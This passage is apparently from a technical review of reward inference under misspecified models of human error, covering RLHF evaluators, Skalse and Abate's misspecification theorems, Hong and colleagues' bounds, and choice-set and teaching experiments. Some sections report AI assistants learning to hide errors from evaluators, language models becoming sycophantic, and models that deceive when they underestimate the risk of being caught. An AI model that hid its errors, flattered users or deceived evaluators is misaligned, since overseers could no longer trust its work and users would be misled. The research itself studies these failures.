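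Giving the learner a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs can help. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of their examples with an evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them, while a learner that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

The evaluator's answers may also contain too little information to determine her values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so her answers determine only an average of the values she gives the two cases. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for hiding errors could fit her answers perfectly if it gave the alternative a low enough value. Without this ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of her beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values,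 although how far such guarantees extend is a separate question.

These simulations are very small, and nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. But the mechanism is plausible, because crowdworkers miss errors in confident text. Lang and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies in which deceptive behaviour appeared when evaluators saw only part of the situation or had limited time.

### Can a false model trap the agent?

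In the examples so far, the agent's beliefs don't affect which answers it gets. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study agents whose actions determine what they observe. They argue that this can make sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, a stable habit even when honesty would earn more approval.

Their agent can either flatter or be honest, and it wants only approval. Users approve of flattery with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. However, the agent assumes that a single number θ determines both: it expects approval with probability θ if it flatters and 1 − θ if it is honest. If it flatters a fraction f of the time, the θ with the smallest KL divergence is

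θ* = f × p_S + (1 − f) × (1 − p_H)

The agent prefers flattery when θ* is above a half. Suppose users approve of flattery 60 per cent of the time and honesty 90 per cent. An agent that always flatters learns that θ is 0.6, infers that honesty would earn approval only 40 per cent of the time, and never tries it. An agent that is always honest learns that θ is 0.1 and stays honest. The outcome depends on where it starts:

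| Approval rates | Agent with the false model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty above 50%, flattery below | Honest | Honest |
| Flattery above 50%, honesty below | Flatters | Flatters |
| Both above 50% | Can get stuck on either | Picks whichever earns more |
| Both below 50% | Can switch back and forth | Picks whichever earns more |

The mathematics is correct, but its assumptions fit RLHF poorly. The agent's model is false only if p_S and p_H don't add up to 1. When a person chooses between a flattering reply and an honest one, exactly one reply wins, so p_S and p_H add up to 1 and the trap disappears. It could arise only when people rate replies separately, for example with a thumbs up or down.

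Even then, the agent stays trapped only if it stops experimenting. With approval rates of 60 and 90 per cent, it escapes if it is honest more than 20 per cent of the time. Training methods that directly compare the rewards of different replies wouldn't require the assumption that approval for honesty falls as approval for flattery rises. Xu and colleagues assume that AI systems have such a model rather than finding one inside them.

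They tested their predictions on six language models without training any of them. Each model played a repeated game for 50 rounds and could see the last ten results. When only one of honesty and flattery earned approval more than half the time, the models nearly always chose that one, as an agent with a correct error model would.

The other two regions should distinguish the theories, but the evidence there is weak. When both approval rates were high, the amount of flattery varied widely, which Xu and colleagues interpret as models getting stuck. However, these results combine cases in which honesty earned more with cases in which flattery did, so a correct learner's behaviour would vary too. When both rates were low, the models often switched, but so would any player that tries something else after a failure.

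A second game in the same paper, about deception, is a simpler example of KL projection. Honesty earns 10, successful deception earns 100, and getting caught loses 100, so deception earns more on average only if the risk of getting caught is below 45 per cent. An agent that can't conceive of a risk above 10 per cent will settle on 10 per cent even if it gets caught far more often, and will keep deceiving. Xu and colleagues used prompts to make models overconfident in this way, and the models deceived almost every time, even when the true risk was close to 100 per cent. But the models may have been following the prompt rather than learning from their results, so this doesn't show that training creates such limits.

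The trap is more plausible for an agent that chooses its own questions, since a false belief could stop it from asking the question that would correct that belief. But sycophancy can arise without the trap. If people approve of flattery more often than honesty, even an agent with an accurate model of their approval will flatter them. The participants in *PRISM-X* preferred the more sycophantic models, so this simpler explanation probably accounts for much of the sycophancy in real systems. In that case, the developers hold the false model, because they assume that people value whatever they approve of.

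## How far can the inferred values be from the true ones?

An agent with a false model of human error infers the values that, under that model, best predict a person's answers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that under certain assumptions, a better error model guarantees more accurate inferred values. Skalse and Abate conclude that even a very slightly wrong error model can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. These conclusions can both be true because the two groups measure error differently and allow for different sets of possible values.

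### A small bias with a large effect

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by its parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The agent infers the parameters that make the person's choices most likely under its model of human error. The researchers measure how wrong this model is by the KL divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the ones the model predicts for someone with the same θ. They measure the error in the inferred values by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

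Their first result is negative. It applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any error model, any dataset and any positive number ε, they construct a person whose behaviour has a KL divergence from the model of less than ε in every situation. But the parameters that the agent infers from the dataset are at least half as far from hers as any two candidates are from each other. (The theorem as printed promises a squared error above half the largest possible, which can't happen if the agent's estimate is in the middle of the range.)

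In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She values low numbers more if θ is near 0 and high numbers more if it is near 1. Her θ is near 0, but she overvalues a very narrow band of numbers around 1, and is about a billion times more likely to pick one of them than the agent's model predicts. The agent sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. Narrowing the band brings her overall behaviour as close to the model as we like.

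The theorem requires every action in the dataset to be the person's most likely one, but the data can still be very unusual, because with continuous actions she may almost never pick the most likely number. If the KL divergence in the example is 0.01 nats, she picks a number from the band only about once in 2,000 choices. The agent infers badly wrong values because its data consist entirely of these rare choices. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such data may be unrepresentative, and consider the scenario unlikely in practice.

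### When a better model guarantees better values

Their second result assumes "strong log-concavity". This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards by at least some amount c in every direction. The likelihood then has a single peak, and moving away from it always costs at least c/2 times the squared distance. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL error of the model

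Here the KL error is an average over the situations the person actually encounters, and it concerns only her true θ. With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The agent picks the θ with the smallest KL divergence from her behaviour.
2. Because of the curvature, the divergence at her true θ must be larger than this minimum by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two.
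3. The minimum can't be negative, so c/2 times the squared distance is at most the divergence at her true θ, which is the KL error of the model.

Hong and colleagues assume that both the person and the model are log-concave, but this argument requires it only of the model. That makes the result more useful, because researchers can check whether their own model is log-concave but not whether a person is. Dragan said in her 2023 talk that the assumption "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

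Suppose a woman chooses between A and B, and θ is how much more she values A than B, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent assumes a Boltzmann model with β = 1, but a habit adds 0.3 to A. If θ is actually 0, she picks A 57 per cent of the time, while the model predicts 50 per cent, so the KL error is 0.011 nats. The agent infers that θ is 0.3, a squared error of 0.09. The curvature is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of picking A, and its smallest value over the whole range is about 0.17. The bound on the squared error is therefore (2/0.17) × 0.011, or about 0.13, which is above the actual 0.09.

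The agent can choose wrongly even when the squared error is small. If the woman values A more by 0.1 and the habit favours B by 0.3, the agent infers that she values B more by 0.2. The squared error is still 0.09, but the agent will now give her the wrong option. Her preference must be stronger than about 0.36, the square root of 0.13, for the bound to guarantee that the agent gets its direction right.

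### How demanding the assumption is

Hong and colleagues require log-concavity to hold separately in every situation, which limits how many parameters θ can have. Suppose two different settings of θ led to the same choice probabilities in some situation. Log-concavity would then make every action more probable at the midpoint between the two settings than at either of them, so the probabilities there would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Any two settings must therefore lead to different choice probabilities in every situation. With K options, only K − 1 probabilities can vary freely, so θ can have at most K − 1 parameters.

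For a choice between A and B, this means the model can have only one parameter. A Boltzmann model with separate parameters for the values of A and B doesn't meet the condition, because adding 1 to both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

The requirement could be weaker, because the three steps above use only the average curvature over all the data. A parameter that has no effect in one situation may have an effect in another. But some parameters may have no effect in any situation, and Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the data determine θ uniquely. RLHF reward models don't meet even the weaker requirement, because different settings of a neural network's parameters can produce identical predictions.

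Log-concavity can also fail with a single parameter. In a small maze, Hong and colleagues found that going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The likelihood then has two peaks, and a small change in the data could move the agent's estimate from one to the other. They reason that log-concavity is natural for simple tastes, because someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes more rewarding.

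They also bound the KL error for two particular biases. If a person's discount factor is γ₁ and the agent assumes γ₂, then

KL error ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

A similar bound applies to someone with false beliefs about what her actions will do. Both bounds shrink to zero in proportion to the bias, but they are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives a bound of 500 nats on the KL error, which is too large to be informative.

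### Tests in two simulated worlds

Hong and colleagues also measured the errors directly. In three small gridworlds, an agent watched a simulated person who could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and had to infer the reward for reaching the goal. Some squares contained lava, and 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. The simulated person either underestimated how often moves went wrong or was short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the KL error, and small KL errors led to small reward errors.

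They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The agent had to infer the pad's location from how simulated pilots flew. These pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

The researchers then collected flights from ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the agent a series of error models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal pilot's. The agent inferred the pad's location more accurately as the human policy's share of the mix increased.

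These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. Each had only one unknown parameter, and in the human test the error model moved in a straight line towards the true one. In practice, correcting one bias could make the inferred values less accurate if it leaves another bias that the first had been cancelling out.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between parameters or rewards. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by 1,000 moves them a long way but doesn't change any decision. Conversely, valuing A more by 0.001 is very close to valuing B more by 0.001, although the two lead to opposite choices. They therefore compare reward functions by how they rank policies. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in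 the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping replaces R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′, with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here Φ can assign any number to each situation. This moves rewards earlier or later without affecting which policy is better.
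- S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. If a ticket wins half the time, for example, a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing can become 5 for each.

The STARC distance ignores all three changes. The calculation starts with the smallest version of each reward function that shaping and redistribution can produce, where size is the square root of the sum of squared rewards. Each version is then divided by its size, which gives a vector of length 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two vectors. It is 0 if the reward functions rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.71 if the vectors are at right angles.

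*STARC* (2023), by Skalse, Abate and four colleagues, proves that a small distance between the inferred and true reward functions is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Worst-case regret is the most a person could lose, as a share of the gap between her best and worst policies, if an agent switched to a policy that scored at least as high as its old one under the inferred reward function.

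### Which errors can a model tolerate?

Let f be the assumed error model and g the way the person really behaves, so that each turns a reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust" to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. f can produce every policy that g can.
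4. f and g are not the same.

The first condition matters most. If a person with the reward function R₂ shows the behaviour g(R₂), and the agent infers a reward function R₁ that would explain this behaviour under f, then R₁ must be close to R₂. The second condition ensures that the agent would also do well if its model were correct, and the third ensures that it never sees behaviour its model rules out.

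For the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, f is provably ε-robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that moves every reward function by at most ε. The inferred values are therefore guaranteed to stay close to the true ones only if people with a bias act exactly as unbiased people with slightly different values would.

If the agent has to recover the exact ranking of policies, the only error the Boltzmann model can contain is a wrong β. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so it is harmless with unlimited data, but it can do harm when there are only a few answers. The proof also requires β to be the same in every situation, although β can differ between people with different values.

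The Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification if the agent only needs to find the best policy. It then tolerates any bias, as long as the best action is always the most common one and no action has zero probability. The optimality model tolerates no misspecification even by this standard. Skalse and Abate call the Boltzmann model's advantage unsurprising, but their theorems give researchers a formal reason to prefer that model.

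### People who hardly care

Skalse and Abate prove that an agent isn't guaranteed to be safe even if the person's policy is always very close to what the error model predicts. This holds for any continuous error model, meaning one in which a small enough change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour. However small the difference between the actual and predicted policies, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can be almost 1.

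When β = 1, a woman who values A over B by 0.001 picks A 50.025 per cent of the time. If she valued B more by the same amount, she would pick A 49.975 per cent of the time. A bias of 0.05 percentage points is therefore enough to make the agent infer the opposite of what she wants. Too little data can have the same effect, because the agent then has only an estimate of her policy.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of their analysis, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that the proof only shows a problem for reward functions very close to zero, which they expect to be unlikely. Someone with such a reward function hardly cares about the outcome, so she also has little to lose. But her choices reveal only β times her values, so she may care a lot and choose very carelessly (a very low β), in which case the mistake would matter much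 more.

In the Boltzmann model, a sufficiently small bias can cause only a small error if the part of the reward function left after removing the effects of shaping and redistribution is neither too small nor too large. Under this restriction, reward functions that rank policies very differently always lead to noticeably different behaviour. Requiring the whole reward function to be large isn't enough, because adding 100 to the value of every outcome makes it large without making the woman care more about which outcome she gets. Anyone who uses the restriction has to justify its limits, and they can't do so from choices without an assumption about β.

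### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that if the discount factor the agent assumed was close to the person's, the inferred ranking of policies would presumably be close to the true one. In 2024 they proved that this isn't guaranteed. If the two discount factors differ at all, the STARC distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, except in worlds where actions don't affect what happens next. The theorem applies to any error model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including the three standard ones.

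Their example has a starting point, a destination and an optional stop on the way. If we add γx to the reward for travelling to the stop and subtract x from the reward for the next leg, the value of the detour stays the same for someone with discount factor γ but changes for anyone with a different discount factor.

A loan has the same structure. Suppose a woman values rewards a year away at 0.9 times their size, while the agent assumes a factor of 0.95, which is also the one she would endorse on reflection. She is willing to accept an offer that is worth 1 to her, but the agent doesn't know how she values its immediate and delayed effects:

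| Effect now | Effect in a year | Value to her now (0.9) | Value on reflection (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +91 | −100 | 1 | −4 |
| −89 | +100 | 1 | 6 |

Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the agent has to draw the same conclusion from each. If it infers that the offer is worth 1 to her, it will help her take a loan that she would reject on reflection.

A smaller difference between the discount factors doesn't remove the problem if the rewards can be larger. With a factor of 0.9, trading 10,000 in a year for 9,001 now is still worth 1 to her, but with the factor of 0.901 that she endorses on reflection, it is worth −9.

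The error can be so large in general for the same reason. Making x very large in one direction or the other gives two reward functions that are almost exactly opposite on reflection but lead to the same behaviour. Any reward function the agent infers must be almost at right angles to at least one of them, or further away. The only exception is inferring that she is indifferent to everything, which has a STARC distance of 0.5 from any real preference.

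A Boltzmann-based agent will choose whatever she chose most often if it stays in the same environment and uses a discount factor of 0.95 both to infer her rewards and to act on them. So the theorem doesn't mean that the agent will act at random. The agent does badly because it copies her short-sightedness, or because someone uses the inferred rewards with a different discount factor.

### Slightly wrong beliefs about the world

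A similar theorem covers the dynamics, meaning the probability of each result of an action. The person may have false beliefs about these probabilities, or the agent may be wrong about the ones she faced. Any difference, even for one action in one situation, rules out a guarantee below 0.5 for any model whose predictions don't change under S′-redistribution.

Their example is a grid on which a person can try to move up, down, left or right. On a slippery floor, she moves in the intended direction a third of the time and along each of the two neighbouring diagonals a third of the time. On a dry floor, she always moves as intended. The following two reward functions have the properties they describe:

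| Actual move | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both reward functions, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 are both 1. On the dry floor, it is worth 1 under the first and −1 under the second. Suppose the floor is dry, but a woman with the second reward function thinks it is slippery. She keeps trying to go right in the hope of moving diagonally, but always moves straight right. An agent that assumes she knows the floor is dry will conclude that she likes moving straight right.

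If she thought the chance of slipping was only 1 per cent, she would have to value a diagonal move at 199 to act this way. As with the discount factor, a smaller error in the model can still make the inferred values just as wrong, but only if her true values are more extreme.

### Why the two sets of results don't conflict

Hong and colleagues consider a family of reward functions with a limited range and parameters that the data can identify. Skalse and Abate prove their strongest negative results by considering every possible reward function, including ones with huge rewards that almost cancel out.

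In the loan example, if no reward can be larger than 100 and the discount factors differ by 0.001, the value of an offer to the woman now and its value on reflection can differ by at most 0.1. Hong and colleagues provide this kind of guarantee. The agent can still get the direction of her preference wrong, but only if she is almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate count this as a serious error because the STARC distance ignores how strong her preferences are.

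Real people probably don't have most of the reward functions that make the negative results so strong. But decisions whose large immediate and delayed effects almost cancel out are common, such as whether to smoke, exercise or borrow money. People are also most likely to be short-sighted in these decisions, so the theorem about discounting is relevant to real decisions.

Skalse and Abate also criticize the positive result because Hong and colleagues assume that a unique reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and leave mostly unexamined whether strong log-concavity is realistic. Hong and colleagues mention both limitations themselves, and warn that someone who relied on their bound when log-concavity failed could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

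Skalse and Abate's results are also limited because they describe the worst case, so a single contrived pair of reward functions can be enough to show that a model isn't robust. Ruling out some reward functions in advance could remove these counterexamples. For example, if only one transition between situations carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But it is hard to ensure that the true reward function is among those that remain.

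They also suggest asking whether the agent's inferred values are probably close to the true ones, rather than always close. If the person's values are very likely to belong to a well-behaved set, and the agent looks for an explanation within that set, then any guarantee that holds for the set probably applies to the agent's inference. They have only outlined this idea so far. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and focuses on models with a constant discount factor, so they leave open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better.

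### Later work

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that reward inference can be very brittle, including in continuous-control tasks. That description fits only the negative theorem in Hong and colleagues' work. In their continuous-control task, Lunar Lander, the error fell steadily as the human model improved.

Some newer results support the more optimistic side by restricting the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adopts a convention that selects one reward function from those that fit the same behaviour. It then bounds the error in the recovered reward by the sum of two terms. The first is the error in the estimated policy, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and by factors that depend on how well the data cover the relevant situations. The second reflects the error in estimating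 long-term values. With a discount factor of 0.98, 1/(1 − γ) is 50. The bound also measures only the distance to the selected reward function, which may not be the person's true one.

Skalse and Abate prove in their longer analysis that, even with a correct error model, there is no useful guarantee about the inferred values when the agent moves to a new environment. Two reward functions that explain a person's behaviour equally well in one environment can rank policies in opposite orders in another, no matter how slightly the dynamics differ.

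One remedy is to watch the person in several environments with different dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose the environment. It first cycles through the available ones, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function it is still unsure of. They assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the person follows the maximal causal entropy model with a known level of randomness. After n rounds, the loss from acting on the inferred rewards in any of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. In their experiments, the agent needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

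Villin and colleagues extend this guarantee to people who don't fit the model, for example because the agent assumes the wrong level of randomness. The extra loss is at most proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of the optimum that the model assumes. This bound is reassuring if the person makes small mistakes, but if she is badly short-sighted, it allows the agent to do about as badly as she does, or worse.

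## Which modelling errors do the most harm in experiments?

Worst-case guarantees don't show how much harm a particular error usually does. Researchers have measured this mostly in small simulated worlds, where they know a person's true values and can compare them with the ones an agent infers. In these experiments, the most harmful errors make the agent think that a person rejected an option when she hadn't noticed it or hadn't planned far enough ahead to consider it. A wrong β usually does less harm, especially if the agent's guess is too low. This ranking is rough, since each group used its own tasks and measures, and most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2022.

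### Irrational behaviour can be more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, because researchers can't choose which biases a real person has or look up her true reward function. They created each bias by changing part of the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

V(s) = max over a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

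Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s. It equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action.

| Part of the formula | Change | Simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann-rational |
| P | Good outcomes seem more likely, or bad ones do | Optimist or pessimist |
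| P | Likely outcomes seem even more likely | Overestimates her control |
| R | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses get their own weight | Averse to losses |
| R + γV | The larger of the two counts for more | Cares about the best moment |
| γ | Lower, or zero after a few steps | Short-sighted |

The main test used 20 random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. An agent watched a person for up to 30 steps and was scored on the probability it then gave to her true reward function. For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which an agent with enough data and exact knowledge of the bias could learn more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones.

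Suppose a woman values A more than B, by either 1 or 3 units. If she is perfectly rational, she always picks A, so an observer can't tell from her choices which it is. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks A 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 95 per cent when it is 3, so the observer can infer the strength of her preference from how often she errs. An agent would need to know this if, for example, getting A meant losing something she values at 2 units.

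Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. The driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping her speed up, and the agent had to infer which of four weights she put on speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever the weight was. With three or five steps, if she cared enough about speed, she tried to overtake the car in front by going off the road.

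| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With four candidates, 25 per cent is no better than guessing. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

### Assuming the wrong bias

These benefits depend on the agent knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an agent that always assumed a Boltzmann model with β = 10. The harm from this mistake was much larger than the differences between biases, so having the right model mattered more than how irrational the person was. In some cases the agent would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. If that prior made all 64 reward functions equally likely, the agent in those cases ended up giving the true one a probability below 1.6 per cent.

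In one example, a grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans no more than four steps ahead can only foresee reaching the bottom one, so she goes there even if the top one is much larger. An agent that models this limit correctly would learn that she values the bottom reward, but nothing about how much she values the top one. An agent that assumes a Boltzmann model instead infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, because otherwise she would have gone to the top.

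Suppose the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1. If we ignore delays and risks, the odds that a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 would choose the top one over the bottom one are exp(30), or about 10 trillion, to 1. The true reward function therefore fits her behaviour so badly that almost any alternative fits it better.

A rough model of the bias may be enough. In many cases, an agent that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann model. The same was true when the agent confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon.

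More recent work suggests the model of the person also matters in larger tasks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help players build houses in Minecraft without knowing the intended design. The best models of the player combined planning towards a goal with imitation of human play. In a study with real players, their assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. These results support using more realistic models than pure planning, but they don't isolate the effect of any one bias.

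### Options she never considered

An agent can also be wrong about the choice set, the options a person is choosing from, as with the shopper who notices only one packet of peanuts. Freedman and colleagues divided such errors into five classes. In three, the person could choose the best option from the real set and the set the agent assumed, combined; in the other two, that option was only in the assumed set. They left out cases in which the person picks something the agent thought impossible, because the agent would then detect that its model was wrong.

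The experiments tested each class in four 20-by-20 grids containing patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her choice set, and the agent inferred how much she disliked lava and delay. Each class had 24 cases, with randomly drawn choice sets. Regret is how much less the agent earned than it would have if it had known her real choice set, so a negative figure means the mistake helped.

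| Could she choose the best option? | The agent's error about her choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The errors in the first three rows are almost harmless on average. If a person chose the best option of all, it is better than the ones she never saw. An agent that wrongly assumes she rejected those options therefore still infers correctly that she would have preferred her choice to them, and it may learn more because of the mistake.

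Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero if the person makes the same choice from the actual and assumed sets of options, and if each pair of actual and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel out.

The last row is much worse because the agent can come to believe the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman dislikes both lava and long walks but can see only two paths, both long and with a lot of lava. She picks the one with slightly less lava. If the agent thinks she also saw some shorter paths with just as much lava, it will correctly infer that she dislikes lava but wrongly infer that she likes long walks. If it also leaves out the path she rejected, and all the paths it adds are shorter and cross less lava, then her path is the longest and has the most lava in the assumed set, so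 the agent will infer that she likes both.

Such disasters were rare. The median regret was zero in every class, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the average in the last row. But the random choice sets weren't meant to be realistic, so the experiment doesn't show how often disasters would happen with real people.

In a separate test, Freedman and colleagues gave the person a more plausible bias. She thought a demonstration had to end at the goal square, while the agent thought she could have stopped anywhere. She had to cross lava to reach the goal in this grid, and the agent drew the wrong conclusion from her willingness to cross it, with a regret of 0.67.

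They suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes the helpful error more likely and the disastrous one less likely. But the robot that misread the peanut shopper had assumed too large a choice set, and none of the options she had actually rejected could correct the mistake. Assuming a large choice set is safer when people notice most of the good options.

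### Is she teaching the robot?

People may behave differently if they know that a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who only pursues her goal, from a pedagogic one, who also tries to make her goal clear. A robot is likewise literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is allowed, and it starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is allowed too. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on each half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is fine. The robot then sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to 1/3, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes she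 is teaching, lowers it to zero. The literal robot's conclusion is too weak if she was teaching, and the pedagogic robot has become certain of something that may be false if she wasn't.

Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than the reverse error. Write U(person, robot) for how well a pair does at a task in which both want the same thing. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

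The first and last inequalities hold because each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds under the assumption that someone who adapts her behaviour to teach a literal robot does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't.

They checked this against demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each person moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Stepping on a given colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration, and they also earned money for the learner's points. These teachers often took detours to visit several safe colours, or walked in loops over safe tiles.

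As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better with the teachers than the pedagogic robot did, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is surprising because the pedagogic robot used a leading cognitive model of teaching, with settings chosen to match demonstrations like the teachers'.

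Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

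### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan then gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted the teachers' behaviour far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function didn't improve. Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can predict people's answers better and still lead to worse inferences about what those people want.

Their abstract example can be restated with drinks. Of three people who want tea, two say "tea" and one says "either". Of six who want coffee, four say "coffee" and two say "either". In an accurate model, both groups say "either" a third of the time, so an agent that starts out thinking tea and coffee equally likely learns nothing from that answer. In a false model, coffee drinkers say "either" two-thirds of the time. This model predicts the answers less well, but an agent that uses it and hears "either" will give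 coffee a probability of 2/3, which is correct because two of the three people who say "either" want coffee.

The false model does better here only because the agent's prior is also wrong. Twice as many of these people want coffee as tea, and the accurate model would also give 2/3 if the prior reflected this. The two errors cancel out, so correcting only one makes the inference worse.

### When a literal robot won't take correction

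Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that literal robots have a serious fault of their own. In their example, a woman and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the woman places the third, and the robot places the last. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. For the other shape, she must place the third block at the side.

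Suppose the robot starts out 70 per cent sure that she wants the tall shape. If she places a block at the side, a literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would do this half the time, so the probability of the other shape rises from 30 to only 46 per cent. The robot then finishes the tall shape, and she can't stop it even if she wants the other one. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the side block is a good move for both shapes.

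A pedagogic robot treats a side block as a signal, since someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed hers on top. With these starting beliefs, the shares of correct shapes work out as follows:

| | She is teaching | She isn't teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 70% | 70% |
| Pedagogic robot | 100% | 65% |

This agrees with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the ranking leaves out the size of the differences. In this task, the pedagogic robot gains 30 points if she is teaching and loses 5 if she isn't, so it is the better choice if there is more than a one in seven chance that she is teaching. These figures assume that she teaches exactly as the model predicts, and the earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that.

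### Overestimating and underestimating β

The Boltzmann model can also have the wrong β. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure, with good reason, that a woman prefers A to B by 1 rather than B to A by 1. It asks her once and then chooses for her. If it assumes that β = 3, it will always follow her answer. If it assumes that β = 0.2, it will pick A whatever she says. This is how often it picks the wrong option:

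| Her true β | Agent assumes 0.2 | Agent assumes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% |

Overestimating her β more than quadruples the agent's mistakes, while underestimating it only doubles them from a low level.

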